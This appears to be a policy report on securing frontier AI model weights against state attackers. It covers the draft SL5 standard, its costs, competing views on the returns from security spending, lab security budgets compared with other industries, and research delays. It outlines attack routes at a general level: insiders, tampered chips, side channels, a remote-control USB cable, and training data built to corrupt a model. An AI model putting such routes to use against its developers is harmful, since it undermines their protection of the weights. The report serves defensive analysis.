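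Attackers can also tamper with hardware before a lab installs it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, warns that this could affect cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. IAPS also thinks today's AI hardware probably has poor defences against side-channel attacks, such as working out encryption keys from a machine's power use. Outside researchers can't easily check because the designs are secret.

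Gekker and colleagues warn that states are recruiting insiders at US technology companies and using deception to get people hired for remote jobs. Ordinary background checks may miss both.

Physical access makes some attacks cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Anyone can buy the cable, but a state is much better at getting someone close enough to plug it in. A lab is in an even weaker position against its own state, which can use its legal powers and police to get the weights. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret.

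### What the draft SL5 standard adds

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft about defending against an attacker at OC5. It covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, and a complete standard would add most of the controls in existing high-security government rules. They mainly have in mind a lab close to automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

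A good commercial data centre already has guards, locks and visitor logs, but SL5 requires more. Every system with network access to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", which follows the construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The rules ban wireless devices, video calls and any windows that safety codes don't require. People enter through two interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. The same rules apply to offices, so a researcher in San Francisco who needs the protected network would have to work in a Red Zone there.

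The racks of computers that process the weights need their own shielding, which has to weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, normal SCIF construction, with foil between layers of drywall, can't do this. The builder has to shield all six sides and fit special doors and filters. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether labs need the full 100 decibels.

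The hardware requirements go beyond the confidential computing that labs can buy today. An AI chip must keep its data secret from the computer that hosts it, even if an attacker fully controls that computer. It must also encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this, and commercial chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. An intruder may also be able to combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the chip could allow only approved sequences, or the lab could bundle operations into larger units and check each bundle. A lab can't add most of these features to chips it already owns, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to design them in.

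Many companies check their direct suppliers, but under the draft a lab also has to pass its security terms down to subcontractors and investigate suppliers four or five steps away. It inspects critical parts, for example by X-ray, tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting them, and may have to develop a component itself if it can't trust any supplier. Training data and other outside material also count as supplies, because they can contain text or code meant to corrupt a model. They stay in a physically separate area until they pass automated screening, and people review anything it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

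The five sensitivity levels for jobs apply to outside developers as well as employees. Every two-person approval involving the weights must include at least one custodian at the highest level. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. Labs also need an equivalent way to vet staff who aren't US citizens. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart said that labs have a very high proportion of such staff and that US government clearances take too long for the industry. Gekker and colleagues describe two options. The government could extend its clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or investigators could use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance.

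The protected network has no outside connections. Traffic between its sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that one flaw can't expose it. Each Weight Enclave, the area that holds the weights, must be in a single building and can't connect directly to another enclave. Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions might prevent a lab from training one model across several data centres, or force it to exchange updates by courier once a day.

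Such a network can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was an open question whether a lab could keep answering users' requests at SL5. A lab that kept a second, less protected copy of the model for customers would give the attacker an easier target. Besides slowing research, SL5 may therefore cost a lab the income from its best model.

### Published costs

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost for any control. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Under this proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the technology would first be tested in small pilot sites. The US government would then own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners. Nevo doesn't say how many facilities the money would pay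 for, or how much of it would go on security rather than chips and power.

*Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine *Area Development*, puts the average cost of building a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that rate, a hypothetical data centre of one million square feet would cost $350 million to $1 billion.

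The building's share of spending leads to a similar conclusion. McKinsey forecasts that about 15% of investment in AI infrastructure will go on land, materials and site development, which would be $3 billion for a $20 billion data centre. If the SL5 rules doubled that cost, the whole project would cost only 15% more. So if Nevo's figure includes chips and power, most of it probably pays for the data centre itself.

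These calculations leave a lot out. SCIFs can be as small as a shipping container and don't normally hold thousands of chips that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The prices are for ordinary SCIFs, so they probably don't cover the extra shielding around the racks. They also date from early 2025, when the US government was about to tighten its SCIF rules.

A lab could make a better estimate with the method in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The estimator starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary office building, adjusts it for size and location, then applies factors for the security features, with separate factors for construction and security labour. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME), shows why labour affects the cost.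 Monitors with Top Secret clearance watch the construction, and everything that goes into the room, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", must be inspected and then held in secure storage. For SL5, the lab would start with the cost of an ordinary data centre instead of an office. The cost would also depend on when the lab adds security, since IAPS notes that including it in the original design is cheaper than adding it later.

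Running costs could be large too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that containing an intrusion may mean shutting down expensive computers. A $20 billion data centre written off over five years costs about $11 million a day, even when idle. Shutting it down for a two-week investigation would lose the lab about $150 million of computing time.

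Neither RAND's study nor Nevo's proposal gives a cost for SL4. They and the draft standard also give no costs for vetting staff, developing secure chips or guarding the sites. Nuclear plants would be a useful comparison, and Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a legal precedent for screening staff, but none of these sources gives the cost of nuclear security. Without such figures, nobody outside the labs and governments can compare actual spending with actual risk, so arguments about returns at this level depend on reasoning and expert judgement.

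### The case for diminishing returns

Each extra layer of security removes less risk than the one before. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. Suppose each of the two, four or eight layers that RAND calls for at SL3, SL4 and SL5 stops half of the attacks that reach it. The middle column shows the chance of theft if the layers are independent. The last column adds a 10% chance that the state has one method that defeats all the layers at once, such as a backdoor in the chips.

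| Layers | Theft chance, independent layers | Theft chance, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% |

If the layers are independent, going from two to four reduces the risk by 19 percentage points. Going from four to eight reduces it by only six, even though the lab adds twice as many layers. If the layers share a weakness, adding more never gets the risk below 10%. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, so the return per dollar would fall even faster than the table suggests.

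The attacker may also be able to outspend the defender, or get more for its money. A single OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, which could exceed a lab's whole security budget. Even a much richer defender could be at a disadvantage. A $30 billion national programme that put a tenth of its budget into security would spend $3 billion to stop an attack costing at most $1 billion.

Going beyond SL4 may still be worthwhile despite falling returns. If a theft would cost society $100 billion, the last six percentage points are worth almost $6 billion. If the lab counts only its own loss of $10 billion, they are worth less than $600 million. The government might therefore want to pay for the last four layers when the lab doesn't.

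RAND's findings support this view up to a point. Its high feasibility scores for OC5 describe an average company at SL1, so they don't show how many routes would stay open at SL4 or SL5. RAND's assumption that states have methods unknown to security experts is more relevant, because a lab can't deliberately close a route it doesn't know about. If the experts who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation are right, returns at this level are close to zero.

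Foreign attackers also frequently breach high-security government systems, according to IAPS. But many of those systems hold documents that many people need to read, so the breaches are weaker evidence about protecting model weights than about protecting algorithmic insights.

### The case for a step

The opposite view is that a lab gets little protection until it closes the last good route, and then gets a lot at once. The earlier lab with four open routes was in this position against OC4. Its first two purchases hardly reduced the chance of theft, but the complete set was well worth the money.

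The draft standard gives examples of controls that depend on one another. An attacker who can change a chip's firmware, the software built into it, can switch off its memory protection and encryption. One who can alter the chip during manufacturing can get around every other protection on it. A lab that pays for shielded rooms and careful vetting could still lose its weights because it bought ordinary chips, and a lab with secure chips but no guards could lose them to someone who walks out with a disk.

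Whether the full set of controls is worth buying depends on how likely it is to close every route. Suppose a full programme costs $20 billion, a half-finished one costs $10 billion and achieves nothing, and a theft would cost society $100 billion. If the full programme works, it cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 10%, reducing the expected loss by $50 billion. If it misses a route, it saves nothing. The programme is therefore worth starting if its chance of working is above 40%. It is never worth starting for a lab that counts only its own losses of $10 billion, because even complete success would reduce the lab's expected loss by only $5 billion.

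RAND's warning that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another supports part of this argument. The evidence that a lab can reach SL5 is much weaker. RAND judged it out of reach in 2024, and two years later Thiergart and colleagues still don't know whether private vetting or encrypted long-distance links can withstand the most capable states. A lab might spend the full $20 billion without ever learning whether it had missed a route of attack.

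The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. If the step view is right, a lab would spend money for most of that time without getting much protection.

The large gain could also come before SL5. Some RAND experts considered SL3 enough to stop any attacker. If they are right, the gain comes from completing SL3, and money spent on SL4 and SL5 is mostly wasted.

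### The case for partial protection

Many people who work on this problem take the middle position that incomplete defences still change who can steal the weights and how. In her talk, Thiergart said she hoped labs would reach SL5 but was more certain they could make attacks "a lot more expensive".

Even the leading states mount only a handful of OC5 operations. A lab at SL4 should stop most lesser operations, so a state would have to use one of its OC5 operations on the lab and forgo another target. It may do that for the world's best model, but probably not for every new version.

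Better defences can also reduce the number of states able to steal the weights. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If SL4 leaves only two of them capable, the chance falls to 19%. If those two try harder in response and raise their chances to 30% each, it rises to 51%. Even then, fewer states are likely to end up with the model. Thiergart notes that China isn't the only foreign power with strong hackers and reasons to attack.

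Forcing a state to use riskier methods also helps. An operation that needs a person in the building can end in an arrest, and the lab may then discover what else that person did. A state that can work remotely risks less and can try again. Delaying the theft, for example with egress limits, may leave the thief with an outdated model, but this helps less if the old model is already dangerous.

This view has its own weakness, because one theft may be enough for the weights to spread. A state that steals them could pass them to an ally or lose them to another thief. The spending that kept nine other states out would then only have delayed their access.

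The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, which is compatible with all three views. It also found no confirmed public case of stolen weights by December 2025. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were only finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, so modest defences may have been enough to deter states. States could also have stolen weights undetected, or not yet have thought the models worth a major operation.

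### Evidence that could decide between them

The best test would be for people with a state's skills and tools to attack a well-defended system. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies do this every three months for strategically important AI systems. Their teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and sometimes start with an employee's login. Commercial testers can't do all of this.

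To learn how returns change, the teams would have to attack the same system several times as the lab added controls. The three views predict different results.

| View | As the lab adds controls one by one | With the full set in place |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Success becomes less common, but each control helps less than the one before | Some attacks still succeed |
| A step | Success hardly changes until the last control | Success suddenly becomes rare |
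| Partial protection | Attacks take longer, need rarer tools and fail more visibly | Only the strongest teams succeed |

The lab should also add the controls in different orders. Otherwise it might credit the last control added with a gain that came from having the complete set.

Counting successful thefts alone would be a slow way to learn how likely an attack is to succeed. If a team attacked every three months for a year and never succeeded, each attack's chance of success could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After three years without a success, it could still be as high as 22%. The testers should therefore also record how long each stage took, when the lab noticed and which rare tools they used up. These measurements would be useful even if every attack succeeded.

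Tests like these would still underestimate some threats. A friendly team can't threaten an employee's family or spend years placing a spy in a chip factory, and it may not know the methods of foreign intelligence services. The government would probably keep the detailed results secret, so the public might learn only whether a system had passed.

Reports of real attacks could fill part of this gap. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses, and notes that most AI companies don't have to report them. If states kept switching to new routes after labs closed the old ones, that would strengthen the case for diminishing returns. A fall in the number of states making serious attempts would favour the middle view, provided the lab could tell that those states had given up rather than become harder to detect.

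The pilot sites that Nevo proposes could provide the missing cost data. They would be large enough to run models but not to train new ones, so they would show what secure chips, shielding and vetted staff cost in daily use. They would show less about the cost of secure training, where the ban on connecting enclaves could be the most expensive requirement.

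## What labs spend, compared with other sectors

Labs publish little about what their security costs now, and slightly less about what stronger security would cost. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published its total security spending or the share that goes to protecting model weights. Outsiders have to work from company accounts, staff moves and surveys of other industries, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they compare the spending with.

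### What the accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, is the fullest recent source on its finances. The Indian Express (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.0 billion, including $8.0 billion for things other than computing and infrastructure. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares.

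The Indian Express gives no figure for security spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the filing, and a security budget isn't among them. Either the prospectus contains no such figure or the people writing about it left it out.

OpenAI, which is planning its own share sale, has disclosed even less about its security spending. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security but gave no amount, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

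Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the operating expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, as shares of each company's total.

| Company and period | Computing for research | Other computing | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, with other costs | Included under staff |
| Minimax, January to September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
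| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they published when they sold shares. Epoch took the Anthropic figures from news reports of the company's own projections, and calls its estimates somewhat speculative. But they are close to the figures in the prospectus, where computing made up about 71% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 70% for the whole year. By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 53%.

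This breakdown has no column for security because security costs are spread across all the columns. Security engineers count as staff, software licences and outside testers probably count as other costs, and the computers that scan code or monitor traffic count as computing. Anthropic also rents much of its computing from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which guard their own data centres and can recover the cost through their prices. If 1% of Anthropic's computing bill paid for that protection, the bill would include about $90 million of unlabelled security spending over six months.

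The only security cost with a published dollar figure is executive protection, which has little to do with model weights. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.75 million on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million on protection for its president, Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei's private flights added $97,055, bringing the total to about $4.1 million. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026) lists personal protection, home security, and cars with drivers among the items covered.

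These amounts are public because they count as part of the executives' pay, and they are fairly ordinary for a large technology company. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $8.8 million that year on security just for its chief executive, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). Bodyguards might stop an attacker from threatening an executive into approving access to the weights, but they don't protect against a stolen login or a compromised software library.

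### Counting people instead of money

Staff numbers avoid some of these accounting problems, and both labs have moved many engineers to security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in early April 2026, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

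As a rough estimate, if each engineer cost Anthropic $500,000 a year and spent three months on this work, the total would be about $19 million, or 0.1% of the company's operating costs for the half-year. Both inputs are invented, but even five times that amount would be less than 1% of operating costs. The security budget might not include the cost, since the engineers' usual departments may have kept paying them. The estimate also leaves out the value of the new products the engineers would otherwise have built.

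Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, or how many permanent security staff they joined. So the move shows that Anthropic was willing to delay product work, but not how large its normal security effort is. The permanent team may have been too small. The work may also have needed people who already knew the systems, because an engineer who built a service can usually tell quickly which accounts and connections it no longer needs.

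One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to security infrastructure in August 2026. Reuters didn't define the term or say how many production engineers OpenAI has, so the number of people reassigned is unclear.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI told staff that the sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations. The paper doesn't say how long each person took part, so the total could be anywhere from a few person-years to a great many. Some of the 250 may also be the engineers in the Reuters story, so adding the two groups together could count people twice.

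Job advertisements are another possible measure of security spending. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* describes a study of roughly 670 open positions at OpenAI and just over 400 at Anthropic. The study treats each opening as a budget decision and finds that security is one of Anthropic's main hiring areas. The article doesn't give the number of security positions at either company.

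Even a full count of job postings would measure planned growth and turnover, not the size of the security team. A lab that had just filled 100 security jobs would advertise fewer than a lab still trying to fill them. Job titles are misleading too, because an engineer who builds tools to limit access to the weights may be called an infrastructure engineer, while someone with a security title may work on customer fraud.

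### Benchmarks from other industries

Surveys of ordinary companies give a starting point for comparison. One of the better documented is the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment company. They surveyed 587 chief information security officers (CISOs), mostly in the United States, between April and August 2025. On average, the CISOs' companies spent 10.9% of their IT budget, or 0.69% of revenue, on security.

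The CISOs reported their own figures, and they aren't a random sample because IANS recruited some of them from earlier surveys. Only about 8% of the companies (47) had more than $20 billion in yearly revenue, as Anthropic now does. The averages also describe what companies spend, which may not be enough. 11% of the CISOs said they had adequate staff, and 53% called their teams understaffed. However, CISOs have a reason to want more staff, and Artico makes money by recruiting security executives.

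Financial and technology companies each made up 21% of IANS's sample, and health care made up 11%. Security budgets grew by more than 5% in financial services, insurance and technology, compared with 4% overall, and health care was among the slowest-growing sectors. IANS's public summary gives some growth rates by sector, but no ratios or figures for spending per employee. Spending per employee would be a poor measure for labs anyway, because a lab with a few thousand staff can hold weights worth more than all the assets of a much larger employer.

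Financial Express' *Firms brace for wider AI cyber risks, likely to raise spending* reports that companies in India spend about 8–10% of their IT budgets on security, and that those in banking, financial services, insurance and health care spend 10–15%. The article attributes these figures to "current industry benchmarks" without naming a survey. The executives it quotes expect the overall share to reach 15–20%, and several work for companies that sell security products.

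*CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), from RH-ISAC, a security information-sharing group for retail and hospitality, shows how unreliable such averages can be. The group's members spent an average of 5.8% of their IT budgets on security in 2025, and their IT budgets averaged 3.9% of revenue. Multiplying the two gives about 0.23% of revenue, yet the survey's average for security is 0.75%. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact amounts, and RH-ISAC averaged the midpoints, leaving out the highest range for two of the three measures. The median answer for security was between 0% and 0.5% of revenue, so a few heavy spenders may have pulled the average up. The IANS figures are also averages, so a typical company may spend less than they suggest.

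| Group | Share of IT budget | Share of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors, IANS | 10.9% | 0.69% | 587 CISOs, 2025 |
| Retail and hospitality, RH-ISAC | 5.8% | 0.75% | Midpoints of ranges, 2025 |
| Indian companies, Financial Express | 8–10% | Not given | No survey named |
| Indian finance, insurance and health care, Financial Express | 10–15% | Not given | No survey named |

A later IANS survey suggests these ratios won't rise sharply soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026) reports that 55% of the 500 security executives surveyed had flat or shrinking budgets. Budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies but at only 52% of publicly listed ones. Anthropic is about to go from venture-backed to publicly listed, but its budget could keep growing, since the gap may exist because venture-backed companies are often younger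 and expanding faster.

None of these surveys gives a ratio for defence contractors, companies that handle classified work or nuclear sites, which would be closer comparisons for a lab that expects state attackers. The IANS sample has no defence category, and all utilities together make up only 2% of it, or about 12 companies. An IT ratio would also miss much of what such organisations pay for. A nuclear site needs armed guards and fences, and a contractor doing classified work needs vetted staff and approved rooms. Much of this may fall outside the CISO's budget. A fair comparison would have to include cyber security, physical security and vetting for both the lab and the organisation it is compared with.

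### Why the denominator matters

A company can spend more on security every year while security's share of its IT budget falls. IANS found that the average share dropped from 11.9% in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025, although security budgets grew by 4%. If the same companies had answered both times, their IT spending would have grown by about 14%. IANS attributes the drop to a rebound in IT spending driven by AI and cloud infrastructure. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) describes the same pattern at large companies.

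The effect is much stronger at a lab growing as fast as Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic had tripled its security spending from $30 million in the first half of 2025 to $90 million in the first half of 2026. Both security figures are invented, but the denominators come from the company's reported results.

| Security as a share of | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs | 0.9% | 0.5% |
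| Operating costs without computing | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Revenue | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Security's share falls on every measure, even though the lab buys three times as much security. Leaving out computing roughly doubles the 2026 share but makes the decline steeper, because Anthropic's other costs grew more than eightfold in a year while computing costs grew less than fourfold. Computing is therefore not the only reason the share shrinks.

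The best denominator for security spending depends on the control. Vetting costs depend on how many people need access to the weights, and the cost of guarding copies of the weights depends on how many sites hold them. Neither has to rise when the lab buys more chips for an existing site. Shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips cost more as the lab adds hardware, so it makes sense to compare spending on them with spending on computing. Revenue may loosely track what a lab would lose from a theft, but the theoretically optimal security budget depends on expected loss, which company accounts don't report.

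### What the ratios would imply for Anthropic

The survey ratios give very different budgets for Anthropic, depending on whether its computing counts as IT. The table doubles the first-half results to get yearly amounts. Because there is no separate ratio for technology companies, it uses the IANS average across all sectors. The $1 billion for ordinary IT, such as laptops, office software and business systems, is an invented figure.

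| Denominator | Yearly amount | Security budget at the IANS average | Security budget at the Indian finance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $32.6 billion | $225 million | No ratio available |
| All computing and infrastructure, counted as IT | $17.9 billion | $1.95 billion | $1.8–2.7 billion |
| Ordinary IT only | $1 billion | $109 million | $100–150 million |

These amounts illustrate the method and are not estimates of what Anthropic spends or should spend. Applying the IANS average to all computing gives a budget nearly 18 times as large as applying it to ordinary IT alone. The narrower definition is probably closer to what most of the surveyed companies mean by IT. A car maker wouldn't count its assembly line as IT, and a lab's training chips are more like an assembly line than office computers. But those chips hold the model weights, so a budget that covered only laptops and business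 software would leave out the systems that most need protection.

The budgets also imply very different team sizes. Companies in the IANS survey spent 39% of their security budgets on staff. At that share, and assuming for illustration that each person costs $500,000, a $225 million budget would pay for about 175 people and a $1.95 billion budget for about 1,500. If Anthropic had the smaller team, moving 150 engineers to security would have nearly doubled it, while the same move would have enlarged the larger team by about a tenth.

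Anthropic is growing so fast that even its revenue figure goes out of date within months. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half. At that rate, the same 0.69% would imply a yearly budget of $464 million instead of $225 million. A security team can't usefully double in a quarter, because new staff need time to learn the systems and, for the most sensitive jobs, to pass vetting.

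The ordinary ratios look low compared with the cost of defending against states. The earlier estimate for building a million-square-foot data centre to the standard of rooms for classified intelligence was $350 million to $1 billion. Spread over five years, that is $70–200 million a year, or between a third and nine-tenths of the $225 million budget, not counting pay for guards and security engineers. A lab that spent like an average company would therefore have trouble paying for SL5 even if it knew how to build it.

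Anthropic could afford to spend more than the average on security. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so a $2 billion security budget would use about 1.5% of its cash in a year. It has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, although some of the contracts are conditional or allow either side to cancel. For a lab in this position, skilled staff and research time may limit security more than money does.

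### Why spending is a poor measure of protection

Two labs can spend the same amount and get very different protection, as Labs A and B did in the earlier example. A large budget may mean that a lab takes security seriously, but it may also mean that the lab has too many copies to guard or is paying to clean up after a break-in.

Surveys show the same problem but don't establish how much spending helps. *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), by the consultancy Cognizant, reports a poll of 201 senior US security leaders. Budgets had risen over the past year at 97% of their organisations, yet 83% had suffered an AI-related security incident in the past two years. Some of those incidents happened before the increases and may have caused them. Because nearly every budget rose, the poll also has almost no comparison group. Cognizant found more incidents at organisations where a CISO leads security,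 and thinks this is probably because those organisations detect and report more. A lab that improves its monitoring could look less safe for the same reason.

How a company organises security may matter as well as how much it spends. In a survey of 113 CISOs, IANS (2026) found that 74% of those optimistic about managing AI risk worked at companies with clear ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. IANS concluded that ownership and capacity set the optimists apart, not additional spending. However, the survey measured confidence, and a CISO may be confident only because they have not detected an intrusion.

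Some useful controls cost little to buy. In spring 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most of the cost is probably the time engineers spend finding out which access and connections they still need. A budget would count that time as salaries, if at all, but it would include the full price of an expensive monitoring product even if nobody had set it up properly.

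Spending also does not measure what a lab gives up for security. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run to improve its protection against theft, and that delay would not appear in any security budget.

### What labs could disclose instead

OpenAI has published some results of its security sprint that are more informative than a budget. It closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Of all the reported flaws, 37% were duplicates, and its AI agents could reproduce 19.5% in a running system. OpenAI had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. It also reported a gap between the fixes engineers had added to the code and those running across its systems.

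These figures are hard to judge without totals. Closing 53 issues is much more impressive if there were 60 than if there were 6,000. OpenAI could make the figures more useful by reporting how many serious flaws remain open, how long each has been open and how long a fix takes to reach every affected machine. Even then, the figures would mainly cover software flaws, and a lab that fixed all of those could still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

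Anthropic has taken another approach by publishing goals. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Outsiders can't measure progress toward a goal this broad without numbers. For weight security, the most useful numbers would include how many people and automated accounts can reach the weights, how many sites hold a full copy, and how much data can leave those sites in a day. Outsiders would learn more from seeing the number of accounts with access fall from 500 to 50 than from seeing spending rise by $50 million.

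Test results would be better still, because they measure whether the controls work together. A lab could report which attacker tier its testers imitated, what access they started with, how far they got and how long the lab took to notice them. The starting access matters because testers who fail to get in from the internet have shown little about insiders. They show much more if they start with a researcher's login and still can't copy the weights.

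A budget figure would still have some use if a lab reported weight security separately from fraud prevention, customer privacy and executive protection. Outsiders could then see whether spending on weight security had grown, particularly if the lab used the same definitions every year and counted staff on loan from other teams. Regulators could also compare that spending with the harm a theft would cause to others, to judge whether the lab was likely to be underspending.

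Labs have a good reason not to publish everything, since exact limits on outgoing data or a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker plan. But many of these measures don't need to be exact. A lab could say that fewer than 50 people have access to the weights, or publish test results after fixing the problems. It could also give the sensitive details to an outside auditor, who would publish only whether the lab had met its targets.

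## The cost in slower research, and the effect of competition

Anthropic has enough cash to pay for guards, shielded rooms and security engineers, but money can't recover time lost to a rival. Security slows research by restricting what researchers can read, cutting their machines off from the internet, adding approvals, narrowing hiring and sometimes postponing a training run. For a lab in a close race, these delays may be a bigger loss than all the money in its security budget.

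### How security slows research

If small delays from security controls take up 55 minutes of every researcher's eight-hour day, the lab loses about 11.5% of its research time, as much as if it closed for six weeks a year. Progress would probably slow by less, because experiments keep running while people wait. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety plans, estimates that making a lab's staff ten times faster would speed up its progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. If the same relationship held for small changes, a 10% drop in staff speed would slow progress by about 5%.

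Compartments limit how many colleagues each researcher can share code and results with. Suppose a lab divides 500 researchers into ten compartments of 50. Only about 10% of pairs of researchers can then discuss their work. Most of the other pairs would never have talked, but the lab can't know in advance which conversations would have been useful. Teams may also repeat experiments that have already failed in another compartment.

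OpenAI tightened its compartments in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees can see only the projects they are cleared for. Those working on the o1 model, for example, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and added biometric checks. These changes followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said it was not responding to a specific incident. Compartments would do little against distillation, since a customer can collect a model's answers without inside access.

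Staff accounts don't show how much the compartments slowed research. The five people who spoke to Reuters complained of too little restriction. The Indian Express, which carried the story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and encourages creative work. Some OpenAI staff have become more worried about that openness as AI has grown more capable. The companies evidently expect secrecy to hurt hiring and creative work, but there appears to be no public measurement of the effect.

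Isolated networks slow down people who need outside material. Because Anthropic's clusters now block most outgoing traffic by default, a researcher who wants a public dataset or a new software library may have to request an exception or wait for a checked copy.

Waiting for approvals takes up a larger share of research time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose an experiment takes 20 hours of work and four hours of waiting for permission. If AI makes the work five times faster, the whole experiment takes eight hours instead of 24. That is three times faster, and half of the time is spent waiting. Delays on code changes can be longer. RAND recommends a 24-hour wait for them at SL4, so an engineer who needs three attempts to fix a fault would wait at least three days.

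Vetting shrinks the pool of people labs can hire, particularly in an industry with as many foreign staff as Thiergart described. Some candidates can't pass, and others may not want to report their friendships and travel to an employer. Labs in other countries have similar problems. DeepSeek reportedly requires employees to hand over their passports and no longer lets them travel freely outside China, according to The Decoder.

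### The delayed Anthropic training run

The clearest public example of security slowing research is Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next frontier base model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had delayed this stage for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

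Dario Amodei gave more detail in a November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay. If so, Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, although NDTV's headline uses the word "halts". Amodei wrote that the company was acting as a precaution, not in response to an incident or a credible concern about one.

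Anthropic used the time partly for security and partly for alignment, or making models behave as their developers intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect algorithmic insights. Because the essay gives alignment as a second reason, the full six weeks can't be attributed to preventing theft.

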